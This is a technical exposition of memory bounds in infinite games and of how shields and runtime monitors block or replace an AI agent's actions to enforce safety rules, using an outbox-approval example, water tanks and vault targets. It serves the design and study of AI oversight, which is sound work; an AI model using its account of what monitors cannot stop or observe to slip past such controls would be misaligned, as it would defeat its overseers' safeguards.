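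Casares also used this equivalence to prove that deciding whether a given number of chromatic states is enough for a Muller condition is NP-complete. The proof turns any graph into a Muller condition whose labels are the graph's vertices. The condition holds when the labels that occur infinitely often are exactly the two ends of some edge. The number of chromatic states needed is then the smallest number of groups into which the vertices can be divided so that no edge lies inside a group, and computing this number for arbitrary graphs is a classic hard problem. In the example with *n* labels, every two vertices are joined, so each needs its own group. The general number, by contrast, can be computed from the Zielonka tree in linear time.

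Casares, Colcombet and Lehtinen later found a larger gap, in Muller conditions on *n* labels for which general memory grows linearly with *n* and chromatic memory grows exponentially. There is a smaller gap even for safety specifications, one of which needs two states of general memory but three of chromatic memory. Few people would want to impose the condition about exactly two labels on an agent, so these results do not suggest that everyday rules need much more memory when it is updated from labels alone.

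### Converting general memory in a known arena

In a fixed arena, chromatic memory can always replace general memory. Le Roux proved this in 2020, showing that if a strategy uses *q* general memory states in an arena with *n* states, at most 2 to the power *q*(*n*² + 1) chromatic states are enough to replace them. Kozachinskiy (2022), in *State Complexity of Chromatic Memory in Infinite-Duration Games*, reduced the bound to (*q* + 1)ⁿ. For *q* = 2 and *n* = 10, Le Roux's bound is 2²⁰² and Kozachinskiy's is 59,049.

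The new memory holds a table with one entry for each arena state *v*. The entry is a memory state that the original strategy could be in after a play with the same labels that ends at *v*, or a blank if the table records no such play. When a new label arrives, the update follows every move with that label that the original strategy would allow from each filled entry. If several moves lead to the same arena state, the update keeps the memory state from one of them. To choose a move, the new strategy looks up the entry for the current arena state and does what the original strategy would do there with that memory state.

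The new strategy may produce plays that the original never would, but the original could have produced every label sequence that the new one does. Since the specification depends only on labels, the new strategy wins wherever the original does.

Kozachinskiy also proved that the bound is nearly optimal. For all *q* and *n* there is a specification and an arena with *n* + 3 states in which *q* general memory states are enough to win, but a chromatic memory needs at least *q*ⁿ states. The storage needed is more modest, since the table for an arena with a million states and *q* = 2 fits in about 200 kilobytes. For an omega-regular specification, the parity automaton is another chromatic memory, and a designer can use whichever is smaller.

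The conversion bound grows with the arena, so it does not settle whether a specification that needs few general memory states in every arena also has a fixed bound on its chromatic states. *Infinite separation between general and chromatic memory* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that it may not. The paper gives a specification over five labels that needs only two general states, but no finite number of chromatic states is enough for it in all finite arenas.

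Kozachinskiy's Rope Ladder condition uses a ladder with a left and a right position at each height, and a token that starts at the bottom. Each label moves the token, and a sequence of labels satisfies the condition if the token stays below some height forever. If one position is lower than another, applying the same label to both never puts the first above the second.

Two general states are enough because, for each arena state, only the highest positions the token might occupy there matter, and there are at most two of these, one on each side of the ladder. The strategy stores one that is at least as high as the token and plays as if the token were there. Because the labels preserve order, the real token never gets above the assumed one.

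To defeat a chromatic memory with *Q* states, the environment chooses between two sequences of climbing labels that no automaton with *Q* states can distinguish. Both sequences take the token to the same height, but on opposite sides. Further labels then bring it down to height 1 without changing its side. The controller must now choose between two labels. One holds the token if it is on the left, the other holds it if it is on the right, and the wrong choice sends it up forever. A general memory can record which path the play took, but the chromatic memory is in the same state either way. The climbing sequences get longer as *Q* increases, so no single arena defeats every chromatic memory.

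The Rope Ladder condition is not omega-regular. No omega-regular specification can require infinite chromatic memory, because the size of its parity automaton bounds the chromatic memory needed in every arena. A monitor that updates its memory from labels alone may therefore need a large memory to enforce a specification written in linear temporal logic, but never an infinite one. Kozachinskiy left open whether a safety specification with a finite set of labels can have an infinite gap between general and chromatic memory.

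### Moves that leave no label

So far every move has had a label, but some moves do not appear in the log. A monitor's decision to block a tool is often missing, since the log may record only what the agent does next. Chromatic memory cannot change on an unlabelled move, because its update function receives no input. Casares and Ohlmann (2022), in *Characterising memory in infinite games*, also require general memory to stay the same on unlabelled moves. They argue that this version has a cleaner theory, and note that the exact counts known for Muller conditions and for safety specifications hold only when arenas may contain unlabelled moves.

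Suppose a monitor sits in front of an agent with *n* tools. Before each step, the monitor disables one tool without logging it. The agent then uses one of the others, which the log records. The specification requires the agent to use at least two different tools infinitely often. The monitor wins by always disabling the tool that the agent used last, which takes *n* memory states. The monitor makes all its decisions at the same point in the arena, so its choice depends only on its memory state. With fewer than *n* states, there is some tool it never disables, and the agent can use that tool forever.

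Casares proved that two general memory states would be enough for this specification if every move had one of the *n* labels. The controller could then use one memory state to produce a label immediately with its own move and the other to head for a different label. It cannot do this when its decision is unlabelled. A designer who looks up a memory count therefore has to check whether its proof allowed unlabelled moves. This check is unnecessary for chromatic memory and Muller conditions, since Casares also proved that the memory count is the same with and without unlabelled moves.

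The definitions of these arenas exclude loops of only unlabelled moves, because staying in such a loop forever would produce a finite label sequence, which the specification does not classify. The theory therefore does not cover an agent that, from some point on, takes only unlogged actions. The running example avoids this by logging every remaining event as *other*.

### Computing the exact number

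*The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2025) shows that deciding whether *k* memory states are enough is in NP. The result covers both general and chromatic memory, with unlabelled moves allowed.

The certificate that *k* memory states are enough is another deterministic parity automaton, at most *k* times as large as the original. Its states are divided into *k* groups, one for each memory state. Within each group, the states are ranked from better to worse so that the automaton could drop from a better state to a worse one without accepting any new sequence. A strategy that remembers only the group can therefore act as if the automaton were in the worst state from which the strategy can still win. A computer can check the certificate in polynomial time by confirming that the new automaton accepts the same sequences as the original, both with and without the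 extra drops. For chromatic memory, the next group must also depend only on the current group and the label.

Casares and Ohlmann's other result, that finite and infinite arenas require the same number of memory states, also holds for both kinds of memory. It is enough to consider finite arenas up to a triply exponential size. The result matters for language-model agents because the text they read and write has no fixed maximum length, so a faithful model of an agent may have infinitely many states. The memory can stay as small as in the finite case, but the next-move function must then cover infinitely many arena states, and the theorem does not show how to compute it.

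## How many memory states a safety specification needs

If the controller sees the current arena state, it can enforce any omega-regular safety specification from the winning region with finite memory, using the bad-prefix automaton as that memory. As in the proof of the Büchi–Landweber theorem, the controller can run the automaton alongside the play and choose its moves from the arena state and the automaton state. It needs no memory state for *violated*, because no later move can undo a violation. The running example therefore needs at most two memory states.

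A safety specification can require memory because it forbids sequences of labels, so the same move can be harmless after one history and break the rule after another. Textbooks often state that safety games need no memory, but that result applies to games that forbid certain moves of an arena outright. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2024) illustrates the need for memory with the rule that *a* and *b* must not both occur. In its example arena, the environment produces one of the two labels, and then the controller must produce one. To obey the rule, the controller has to repeat the environment's choice, which takes two memory states. The bad-prefix automaton has four states (neither label seen, only *a*, only *b*, and both), or three without the violation state, so it can have more states than the controller needs.

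### Comparing residuals

Each state of the smallest bad-prefix automaton corresponds to one residual, the set of continuations that are still acceptable. If a residual *R* is a subset of a residual *S*, every continuation acceptable under *R* is also acceptable under *S*, so a strategy that wins under *R* also wins under *S*. A controller that does not know which of the two applies can therefore assume *R*, as long as it can still win under *R*.

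This fails when neither residual contains the other. After only *a*, the controller may produce *a* forever but never *b*, and after only *b*, it may produce *b* forever but never *a*, so these two residuals are incomparable. The residual at the start contains both.

Colcombet and colleagues proved that the number of general memory states a safety specification needs is the size of its largest set of pairwise incomparable residuals (an antichain). In the example, this set has two members, which matches the two memory states above.

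That many states are enough. Let *K* be the size of the largest antichain of residuals. For each arena state *v*, list the residuals under which the controller can still win from *v*, and keep only those that contain no other residual on the list. These are pairwise incomparable, so there are at most *K* of them, and we can number them. When the play is at *v* and the memory is in state *i*, the controller plays as if the *i*-th residual on the list for *v* were the real one. A move to *v*′ with label *c* turns the assumed residual into a new one under which the controller can still win. The new one therefore contains some residual on the list for *v*′, and the memory switches to that residual's number. Throughout the play, the real residual contains the assumed one, which is never empty. The real residual is therefore never empty either, so the play never violates the specification.

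The lower bound uses *K* histories *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ with pairwise incomparable residuals. The environment produces one of these histories, and each leads to the same decision point, where the controller has *K* exits. If the controller takes exit *j*, the environment can choose among several continuations. All of them are acceptable after *w*ⱼ, but for each other history, one of them violates the specification. Only exit *i* is safe after *w*ᵢ, so the controller has to distinguish all *K* histories.

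The exits in this arena have no labels, and the count is exact only when arenas may contain such unlabelled moves. Casares and Ohlmann show how much this can matter, using the rule that no label may occur twice in a row. With *n* labels, histories that end in different labels have incomparable residuals, so the controller needs *n* memory states if some moves are unlabelled. If every move has a label, two states are enough. At each decision point, the controller fixes two exits with different labels. It then has to remember only whether the last label was the first exit's label. If it was, the controller takes the second exit; otherwise, it takes the first.

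### One memory state for the running example

If all residuals are comparable with each other, the largest antichain has one member and the controller needs only one memory state. Its move then depends only on the arena state. Conversely, if one memory state is enough in every arena, all residuals are comparable.

The running example passes this test. Every continuation that is acceptable in *tainted* is also acceptable in *clean*, because it contains no *send* before the next *approve*, and after that *approve* the two cases are the same. The residual of *violated* is empty, so it is a subset of both. One memory state is therefore enough to win, although the bad-prefix automaton has three.

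Under the winning strategy, the controller always acts as if the rule had the worst status from which it can still win in the current arena state. In the outbox example, the controller can win from *tainted* when the outbox is empty, so with an empty outbox it never sends or queues a message. When a message is waiting, it can no longer win from *tainted*, so it acts as if the status were *clean* and does not open a record. These two bans are the whole strategy, and they work from every position where winning is possible. If the run starts with a message waiting and a record already open, they also work from the moment an approval arrives, provided it arrives before the timer fires.

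This strategy is a poor way to supervise a useful agent. If the outbox starts empty, the agent can never send anything, even if it has read nothing or has just received an approval. The theorem gives the memory needed to prevent violations, but a shield that must also allow harmless actions may need more.

A limit of 100 tool calls has a bad-prefix automaton with 102 states, one for each count from 0 to 100 and one for the violation. Its residuals are all comparable, since an agent that has made fewer calls can do everything that an agent with more calls can still do. One memory state is therefore enough, but the strategy then treats every optional call as if the agent had already made 100. Colcombet and colleagues derive the one-state result for any counter with an upper limit, provided that no update puts a lower count above a higher one, so the counter may be reset or halved.

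The theorem also covers some rules that are not omega-regular, such as the earlier, stricter approval policy, in which each *approve* permits one *send* and unused approvals accumulate without limit. One memory state is enough for this policy because a controller with more unused approvals can always do at least as much as one with fewer. However, someone still has to compute, for each arena state, the smallest number of unused approvals with which the controller can win.

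A rule with infinitely many residuals may need more memory states in an infinite arena than its largest antichain has members. Colcombet and colleagues describe a bidding rule under which the environment produces some number of *a*'s and the controller must answer with at least as many *b*'s. The largest antichain has three members, and three memory states are enough if every arena state has finitely many exits. If the controller must choose the number of *b*'s in a single move from infinitely many exits, no finite memory is enough, because a finite-memory controller can give only finitely many answers and the environment can exceed them all. This cannot happen with an omega-regular safety specification, which has only finitely many residuals.

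### Memory that reads only labels

The proof above needs general memory because its memory update depends on the arena states before and after the move. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* gives the corresponding condition for chromatic memory. A chromatic memory structure is enough for an omega-regular safety specification in every arena exactly when any two label sequences leading to the same memory state have comparable residuals.

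As the previous section showed, the condition is necessary because a controller that reaches the same memory state after two histories with incomparable residuals takes the same exit after both and loses in one case. The two histories in that section began in different arena states, but the environment can also choose between them from a single starting state.

The condition is also sufficient, by much the same argument as for general memory. Given an arena state and a memory state, the residuals that can occur with that memory state are all comparable, so there is a smallest one under which the controller can still win. The controller plays as if this were the actual residual. For specifications that are not safety specifications, the condition may not be sufficient. For example, the requirement that *a* and *b* both occur infinitely often has only one residual, so every memory structure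 meets the condition, but the controller needs two memory states.

The condition for safety means that a memory structure only has to be tested in finite arenas where the controller makes every move. If it is enough in all of those, it is enough in all arenas, including infinite ones with an opponent. Under the general result about one-player arenas in the previous section, the memory could grow when an opponent was added, but for safety the same structure works.

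Chromatic memory can need more states than general memory, even for a fairly natural safety rule. Let *a* and *b* stand for opening two confidential files, and *c* and *d* for writing to two rival companies. Once the agent has opened both files, it may write to only one of the companies from then on, regardless of which it wrote to before. In terms of labels, *c* and *d* must not both occur after *a* and *b* have both occurred.

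The bad-prefix automaton has seven states: *start*, *only a*, *only b*, *both*, *both then c*, *both then d* and *violated*. The residuals shrink as the play moves through this list, except that two pairs are incomparable. The first pair is *only a* and *only b*. The sequence *b, c, d* breaks the rule after *only a* but not after *only b*, while *a, c, d* breaks it after *only b* but not after *only a*. The second pair is *both then c*, after which a *d* breaks the rule, and *both then d*, after which a *c* does. No three residuals are pairwise incomparable, so two general memory states are enough. The same two memory states can distinguish *only a* from *only b* in one part of the arena and *both then c* from *both then d* in another.

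A chromatic memory cannot reuse its two states in this way. Suppose it had only two states, and let *A* be its state after the sequence *a* and *B* its state after the sequence *b*. These states differ because the two residuals are incomparable. After *b, c* and after *b, d* the agent has still opened only the second file, so the memory cannot be in *A*, and the labels *c* and *d* must both leave *B* unchanged. If the memory starts in *A*, the label *b* leads from *A* to *B*, so the sequence *a, b* also ends in *B*. Adding either *c* or *d* then leaves the memory in *B*, although *a, b, c* and *a, b, d* have incomparable residuals. If the memory starts in *B*, the same argument works with *a* and *b* exchanged.

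Three states are enough. The memory starts in the first state and moves to the second at the first *b*. After that, every *c* moves it to the third state and every *d* moves it to the second. In the first state, the agent has opened either no file or only the first one. In the second, the possible statuses are *only b*, *both*, *both then d* and *violated*, any two of which are comparable. The same holds in the third state, with *both then c* replacing *both then d*.

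### Finding the smallest structure

The three memory states in the example correspond to three overlapping sets of automaton states. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* calls a family of sets like this a monotone decomposition. The sets must cover all states of the automaton and meet two further conditions:

- Any two states in the same set have comparable residuals.
- For every set and every label, some set in the family contains all the states that the automaton reaches from the first set on that label.

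Each set serves as one memory state, and because of the second condition, the label alone determines the next memory state. A chromatic memory with *k* states suffices for the specification exactly when a decomposition into *k* sets exists.

Without the second condition, the task is only to cover the automaton with sets of comparable states. By Dilworth's theorem, the smallest number of such sets equals the size of the largest antichain, which is the number of general memory states. The second condition therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two kinds of memory.

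It also makes the number much harder to compute. An efficient algorithm can find the largest antichain from the automaton, but deciding whether *k* chromatic memory states suffice is NP-complete. A proposed decomposition can be checked in polynomial time by testing which residuals contain which. The hardness proof reduces from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a directed graph has a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once.

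Given a graph with *n* vertices and *m* edges, the proof builds an automaton whose states include the vertices and edges of both the graph and a plain ring of *n* vertices. The labels *in* and *out* take each edge to its start and end vertices. Further labels make every ring vertex comparable with every graph vertex and every ring edge comparable with every graph edge. One state is below all the others and one is above them, and no other states are comparable. The largest antichain has *n* + *m* + 1 members. A decomposition into that many sets must pair each ring vertex with a different graph vertex and each ring edge with a different graph edge. Because of the labels *in* and *out*, the graph edge paired with a ring edge must join the graph vertices paired with the ring edge's two ends. The paired graph edges therefore form a Hamiltonian cycle, and any Hamiltonian cycle gives such a pairing.

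In this construction the general memory count is *n* + *m* + 1 whether or not the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so it is NP-hard even to decide whether a safety rule needs extra states when its memory reads only labels. This is unlikely to matter for everyday rules, whose automata are small. An existing program finds the smallest structures using SAT solvers, which are general-purpose search tools for logical formulas. A designer can also propose a structure by hand and check it in polynomial time, or use the bad-prefix automaton.

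### Keeping one of *k* targets unvisited

Suppose a company splits an encryption key into *k* parts and stores them in separate vaults. An agent may open some of the vaults, but never all of them. In game theory, this is the defender's side of a generalised reachability game. Each target is a set of arena states, and visiting any state in the set counts as visiting the target. The environment tries to visit all *k* targets, and the controller tries to keep at least one unvisited.

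The set of targets visited so far determines the residual, and visiting more targets shrinks it. Two residuals are comparable exactly when one set of visited targets contains the other. By Sperner's theorem, the subsets of size ⌊*k*/2⌋ form a largest family in which no subset contains another. The number of general memory states is therefore the binomial coefficient "*k* choose ⌊*k*/2⌋", which is 6 for *k* = 4 and 20 for *k* = 6.

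The bad-prefix automaton records exactly which targets the play has visited, so it has 2ᵏ states, or 16 and 64 in these two cases. The smaller memory has fewer states, but this saves only one bit of storage in each case, with three bits instead of four and five instead of six.

*Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct construction that shows the bound is exact when *k* is odd, say *k* = 2*p* + 1. The environment visits *p* targets of its choice, the controller then has to visit *p* targets, and finally the environment visits *p* more. To win, the controller must visit exactly the targets that the environment visited first. Otherwise the play has already visited at least *p* + 1 targets, and the environment can visit all the others in the last round. The environment can need even more memory than the controller in such games, up to 2ᵏ − 1 states.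 When the controller loses, the attack the algorithm produces may therefore be larger than any defence the designer would have needed.

The targets in this construction grow with *k*. If every target is instead a single state, a controller that can win needs at most two memory states. It either avoids one fixed target from the beginning, or waits until the play reaches one of two particular targets and then avoids the other. Deciding who wins is also easy in this case, but it is PSPACE-complete if targets may have three states, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

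The case where each target has two states is unsettled. Christof Löding found a game with four such targets in which the controller needs four memory states. Bose and colleagues could not find a game that needs more, and considered it plausible that four memory states are always enough. Fijalkow conjectured that two are enough in arenas whose only cycles are the loops where plays end. Neider (2026) refuted both conjectures in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games*, using games found by computer search.

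In a small example game, the environment first visits target 1 or target 2, the controller then has to visit target 1 or target 2, and every play visits target 3 at the end. The controller wins by visiting the same target as the environment, so it needs two memory states to record which target that was. With only one memory state, it always makes the same choice, and the environment wins by visiting the other target first.

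Neider's game requiring three memory states has five targets and no cycles. The environment begins by choosing one of three paths to a common state. The first path visits targets 1 and 3, the second visits 2 and 3, and the third visits 2 and 4. The environment then chooses which of two decision points the controller faces. At one, the right move depends on whether the path visited target 4, and at the other, on whether it visited target 2. The first path visited neither target, the second visited only target 2, and the third visited both. Any two paths therefore require different moves at at least one decision point, so the controller's memory has to distinguish all three.

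The other two games have cycles. In one, the environment can leave any one of five targets unvisited on its way to the controller's only decision point. The controller has five options there, all of which eventually lead back to the same point. Each option avoids one target but lets the environment visit any one of the other four. The controller must always choose the option that avoids the unvisited target, so it needs five memory states. The second game works the same way with six targets and needs six memory states. The difficult part was building these arenas with only two states per target.

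The lower bounds also hold for any larger number of targets, because adding targets that every play visits at the start changes nothing else. They apply to chromatic memory too, since general memory can do everything that chromatic memory can. For six targets with two states each, the worst case requires at least 6 and at most 20 general memory states. Nobody knows whether this number keeps growing as the number of targets increases. If it stays below a fixed limit, deciding who wins would probably be easier than with three-state targets, because an algorithm could guess a small strategy for the controller and check whether the environment can beat it.

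## How a shield enforces a safety specification

The memory counts in the previous section apply to a controller that only has to avoid violations. One memory state was enough for the running example, but the resulting strategy never let the agent send anything from an empty outbox. A shield should also allow harmless actions so that the agent can do its work, and this can take more memory.

Preventing violations is also harder than detecting them. A monitor that only detects them runs the bad-prefix automaton on the log and raises an alarm when the automaton reaches *violated*, but by then the message has gone out. To prevent the violation, a monitor may have to act several steps earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. Refusing a read in the outbox example is a similar precaution.

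### Halting, editing and replacing

Schneider's monitors can intervene only by halting the program they watch. Before each step, the monitor checks whether a "security automaton" has a transition for it. If it does, the step goes ahead, and otherwise the monitor terminates the program. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety specifications. They must judge the run so far without knowing what comes next. They cannot allow an unacceptable prefix that later events would make acceptable, because the program might stop before those events happen. They must also stop every unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

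Halting monitors are easy to combine. If two of them run on the same program, the program can take a step only when both automata allow it, so the monitors enforce both rules.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts how Bauer, Ligatti and Walker classified monitors by whether they can suppress single events, insert new ones, or do both, and by how freely they may change runs that were already acceptable. Monitors that can both suppress and insert events, called edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety specifications. One such rule is that an *approve* must eventually follow every *read*. The monitor can withhold a *read* and everything after it, then release the whole batch once an *approve* arrives. If no *approve* ever arrives, the *read* stays withheld, so the released events still satisfy the rule.

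Withholding events suits a message queue better than an agent. An agent usually needs the contents of a record before deciding what to do next, and a withheld read returns nothing. The monitor must also be able to hold back the approval. If the approval takes effect first and the read runs afterwards, the read still has no approval after it. Withheld events also take up memory, and when a bounded buffer fills, the monitor has to discard an event.

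*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware controllers, which must produce an output at every time step. Such a shield cannot halt the system, insert a step or wait to see what comes next, so it replaces a wrong output within the same time step.

One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, and they must be red for both before the green light passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has the green light and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can turn the highway's light back to red, or it can turn both lights red. It cannot determine which of these outputs the controller should have produced, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity. After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller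 for at most a fixed number of steps, unless a second violation occurs during those steps.

A monitor that must keep the system running can enforce fewer specifications than one that may halt it. Schneider notes that some safety specifications allow no next step after certain histories. A halting monitor can stop the system at that point, but a shield must prevent the run from reaching such a history.

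### Monitors that remember little

Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it remembers only which events have occurred, not their order or number. Such a monitor can enforce several well-known security policies. The Chinese Wall policy, for example, bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. Another policy classifies programs by what they do, so a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

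Some rules depend on the order of events. Fong's proof uses a policy that permits only the sequences *a, b, c, d* and *b, a, d, c* and their prefixes. The monitor stores the same set of events after *a, b* as after *b, a*, so it cannot permit *c* after one and forbid it after the other. It cannot enforce the running rule for the same reason. A *send* is allowed after *read, approve* but breaks the rule after *approve, read*, although both histories contain the same events. The set is enough to enforce Schneider's original rule, which forbids all sending after a read.

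Fong also considered monitors that can erase events from the set. Such a monitor can enforce the running rule if an *approve* erases the *read*. It still cannot enforce some policies, because two events can form eight sequences of length three but only four sets. The monitor therefore cannot distinguish some of the sequences, and a policy may allow one of these and forbid another.

Fong arranges the possible restrictions on a monitor's memory in a lattice. Monitors that remember the full history are at the top, and monitors with one state, which always give the same answer to the same request, are at the bottom. Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008) limited the amount of history instead of its kind, and classified policies by how much of it a monitor has to store. In all these models, a monitor that lets through exactly the acceptable runs must distinguish any two histories with different acceptable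 continuations.

### Events that a monitor cannot stop

Basin and colleagues worked out which rules a halting monitor can enforce when it can observe some events but not prevent them. Apart from two technical conditions, a rule is enforceable exactly when every run that violates it has a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor could have stopped.

Deadlines fail this test, as Schneider's limit on waiting times did. If a delivery must follow every request within three time units, a request followed by three clock ticks is still acceptable, but the fourth tick violates the rule, and the monitor cannot stop it. A monitor can, however, enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure. It cannot stop the failure or the clock, but only a login can break the rule, and it can stop logins.

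A small finite automaton recognises the delivery rule, so a rule can be omega-regular and still be unenforceable in this sense. If the rule is given as a deterministic automaton, enforceability is simple to check by searching for a state that an acceptable run can reach and from which an unstoppable event leads to a violation. The problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic finite automata. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide the question if the automaton also has an unbounded stack, even when the monitor can stop every event.

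A monitor could still prevent missed deadlines by refusing every request. The definition Basin and colleagues use excludes this by requiring transparency as well as soundness. A sound monitor stops every violation, and a transparent one never stops a run that complies with the rule. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies similar conditions to safeguards for AI systems. Such a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls, and it can base its decisions only on what it observes.

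Shields are not transparent in this strict sense. In the outbox example, the shield blocks a read while a message is waiting, even though the read does not yet break the rule and an approval may still arrive in time.

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s to control factories and similar systems, describes what the shield does here. Suppose a supervisor must keep a system's behaviour within a set of finite sequences that contains all prefixes of its members. The set is controllable if no unstoppable event can lead out of it. The set of sequences that obey the running rule is not controllable when there is an outbox with a timer. The supervisor then enforces the largest controllable subset, which always exists because the union of controllable sets is controllable.

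### Building the table of allowed actions

To build a shield, we start with a finite model of the environment and the bad-prefix automaton, and combine them into a product as in the proof of the Büchi–Landweber theorem. We then compute the winning region backwards:

1. Remove every product state in which the rule is already violated.
2. Remove every state where the environment moves next and some move leads to a removed state.
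3. Remove every state where the agent moves next and all its actions lead to removed states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the winning region. When the agent moves from one of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region. At least one such action always exists, because step 3 would otherwise have removed the state.

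This calculation assumes that the shield chooses the agent's actions, although a learned agent may choose the worst action available. This makes no difference for a safety specification, because every allowed action keeps the run inside the winning region, and a run that stays there never violates the specification.

In the outbox example, suppose the agent's only actions are to read a record, send a message at once, queue a message or do nothing. The environment then makes one move. An approval can arrive, the timer can dispatch a waiting message, or nothing can happen.

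The calculation first removes the states in which the rule is violated. It then removes the pair (waiting, *tainted*) when the environment moves next, because the timer can dispatch the message. When the agent moves next from this pair, sending breaks the rule at once and every other action leaves the message waiting and the record open, so the calculation removes the pair there too. After that nothing changes. The three winning pairs found earlier remain, with these allowed actions:

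| Outbox and rule status | Read | Send at once | Queue | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty, *clean* | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| empty, *tainted* | allowed | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| waiting, *clean* | blocked | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Of the three blocked actions, only sending at once in *tainted* breaks the rule by itself. A security automaton without a model of the outbox would block only that action.

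A larger example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The product has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill a tank that starts at 94.

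The tank also shows that shields cannot be combined as easily as halting monitors. A shield for the water level alone would let the valve open at 97 litres, since one second adds at most 2 litres. If the level then reached 99, this shield would allow only closing the valve, while a separate shield for the valve would allow only keeping it open, so no action would satisfy both. A designer therefore has to compute a single shield for both rules, unless some action, such as doing nothing, is always safe under every rule.

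In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, a run counts as won once the environment departs from the model, because the shield's guarantee no longer applies. A coarse model can make the shield block more actions. If a model of the outbox example did not record whether a message was waiting, it would have to allow the timer to send something at any time. No state with an open record would then be winning, so the shield would block every read.

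### Masking and replacing actions

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can come before the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, an approach often called action masking. It can also come after the agent, check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. In the outbox example, when the agent asks to read a record while a message is waiting, the shield could return an error, which amounts to doing nothing.

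Masking requires an agent that can use the list, whereas replacement works with any agent, even one with no information about the shield. To reduce interference, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield can run the highest-ranked safe one. With either placement, the shield must update its memory with the action that ran. If it updated its memory with a read it had refused, its memory would wrongly indicate that the agent had seen a record.

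When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the training procedure can punish the agent for choosing that action, or it can give that choice the reward the replacement earned, even though the unsafe action never ran. If the choice gets the reward, the agent has no reason to stop making it. Even with punishment, nothing guarantees that the final agent avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

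The shield's memory also matters to the learner. When the outbox is empty, the shield allows or blocks a *send* depending on whether a record is open. To an agent that sees only the outbox, the same action in the same state would seem to have different results for no reason. If the agent can also see the shield's memory state, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that learning algorithms with convergence guarantees keep those guarantees under a shield.

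### Why only one shield blocks least

A shield is maximally permissive if it never blocks an action after which the specification can still be guaranteed. For a safety specification and a fixed model, the construction above gives the only such shield.

Every safe shield has to block any action that can lead outside the winning region, because from there the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does later. If an action cannot lead outside, the specification can still be guaranteed, so a maximally permissive shield has to allow it. These two conditions determine every entry in the table of allowed actions. Any two safe shields can also be merged by allowing every action that either of them allows, because both allow only actions that stay in the winning region.

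Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for probabilistic environments. For each action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. If the agent takes the action in that environment, a violation has positive probability whatever the agent does next.

Such a shield never changes the actions of an agent that already keeps to the rule on its own whatever the environment does. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for rules that tolerate a small probability of violation, a shield cannot in general guarantee both that the rule is kept and that compliant agents are left alone.

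A stricter shield can let the agent get more work done than a maximally permissive one. In the example, the maximally permissive shield lets the agent queue a message while the outbox is empty and the status is *clean*, but it must then refuse reads until the timer fires. A shield that stopped the agent from queueing the message would keep reads available. Which is better depends on the task, which the specification does not describe.

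### The memory needed to avoid needless blocking

The previous section showed that the controller can win with as many general memory states as there are residuals in the largest pairwise incomparable set. A maximally permissive shield may need more, because it also has to distinguish comparable residuals. In the running example, the shield must allow a *send* from an empty outbox in *clean* and block it in *tainted*. The outbox is the same in both cases, so the shield needs two memory states, although the controller can win with one.

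The same argument works for every safety specification with finitely many residuals. Over all arenas, a maximally permissive shield needs exactly as many memory states as the specification has non-empty residuals.

An arena built from one history for each non-empty residual shows that it needs this many. The environment first produces one of these histories, and all of them lead to the same decision point. (If one of the histories is empty, the play starts at the decision point.) Any two histories have different residuals, so some continuation is acceptable after one but not after the other. For each pair, the arena has an exit that produces such a continuation and leaves no further choices. For each history, it also has an exit with a continuation that is acceptable after that history, so the agent always has a safe action.

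After each history, the maximally permissive shield must allow exactly the exits that have acceptable continuations. This set of exits is different for each history, but the arena state is the same, so the shield's memory must be in a different state after each one.

That many states are also enough, because the shield can use the smallest bad-prefix automaton, without its violation state, as its memory. This automaton reads only labels, so the shield needs the same number of states with chromatic memory as with general memory. The two numbers differed in the previous section only because a controller that only has to win can treat alike some histories that a shield must distinguish.

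For the rules discussed so far, the numbers are as follows. The middle column gives general memory states.

| Rule | States needed to win | States needed to be maximally permissive |
|---|---|---|
| No *send* after a *read* until an *approve* | 1 | 2 |
| At most 100 tool calls | 1 | 101 |
| *a* and *b* must not both occur | 2 | 3 |
| After opening both files, write to only one company | 2 | 6 |
| Never open all six vaults | 20 | 63 |
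| One *send* for each *approve*, with unused approvals accumulating | 1 | infinitely many |

All these numbers are worst cases over arenas, so a shield for a particular arena may need fewer states. For example, if the agent has no tool that can send or queue a message, even a maximally permissive shield needs only one state to enforce the running rule.

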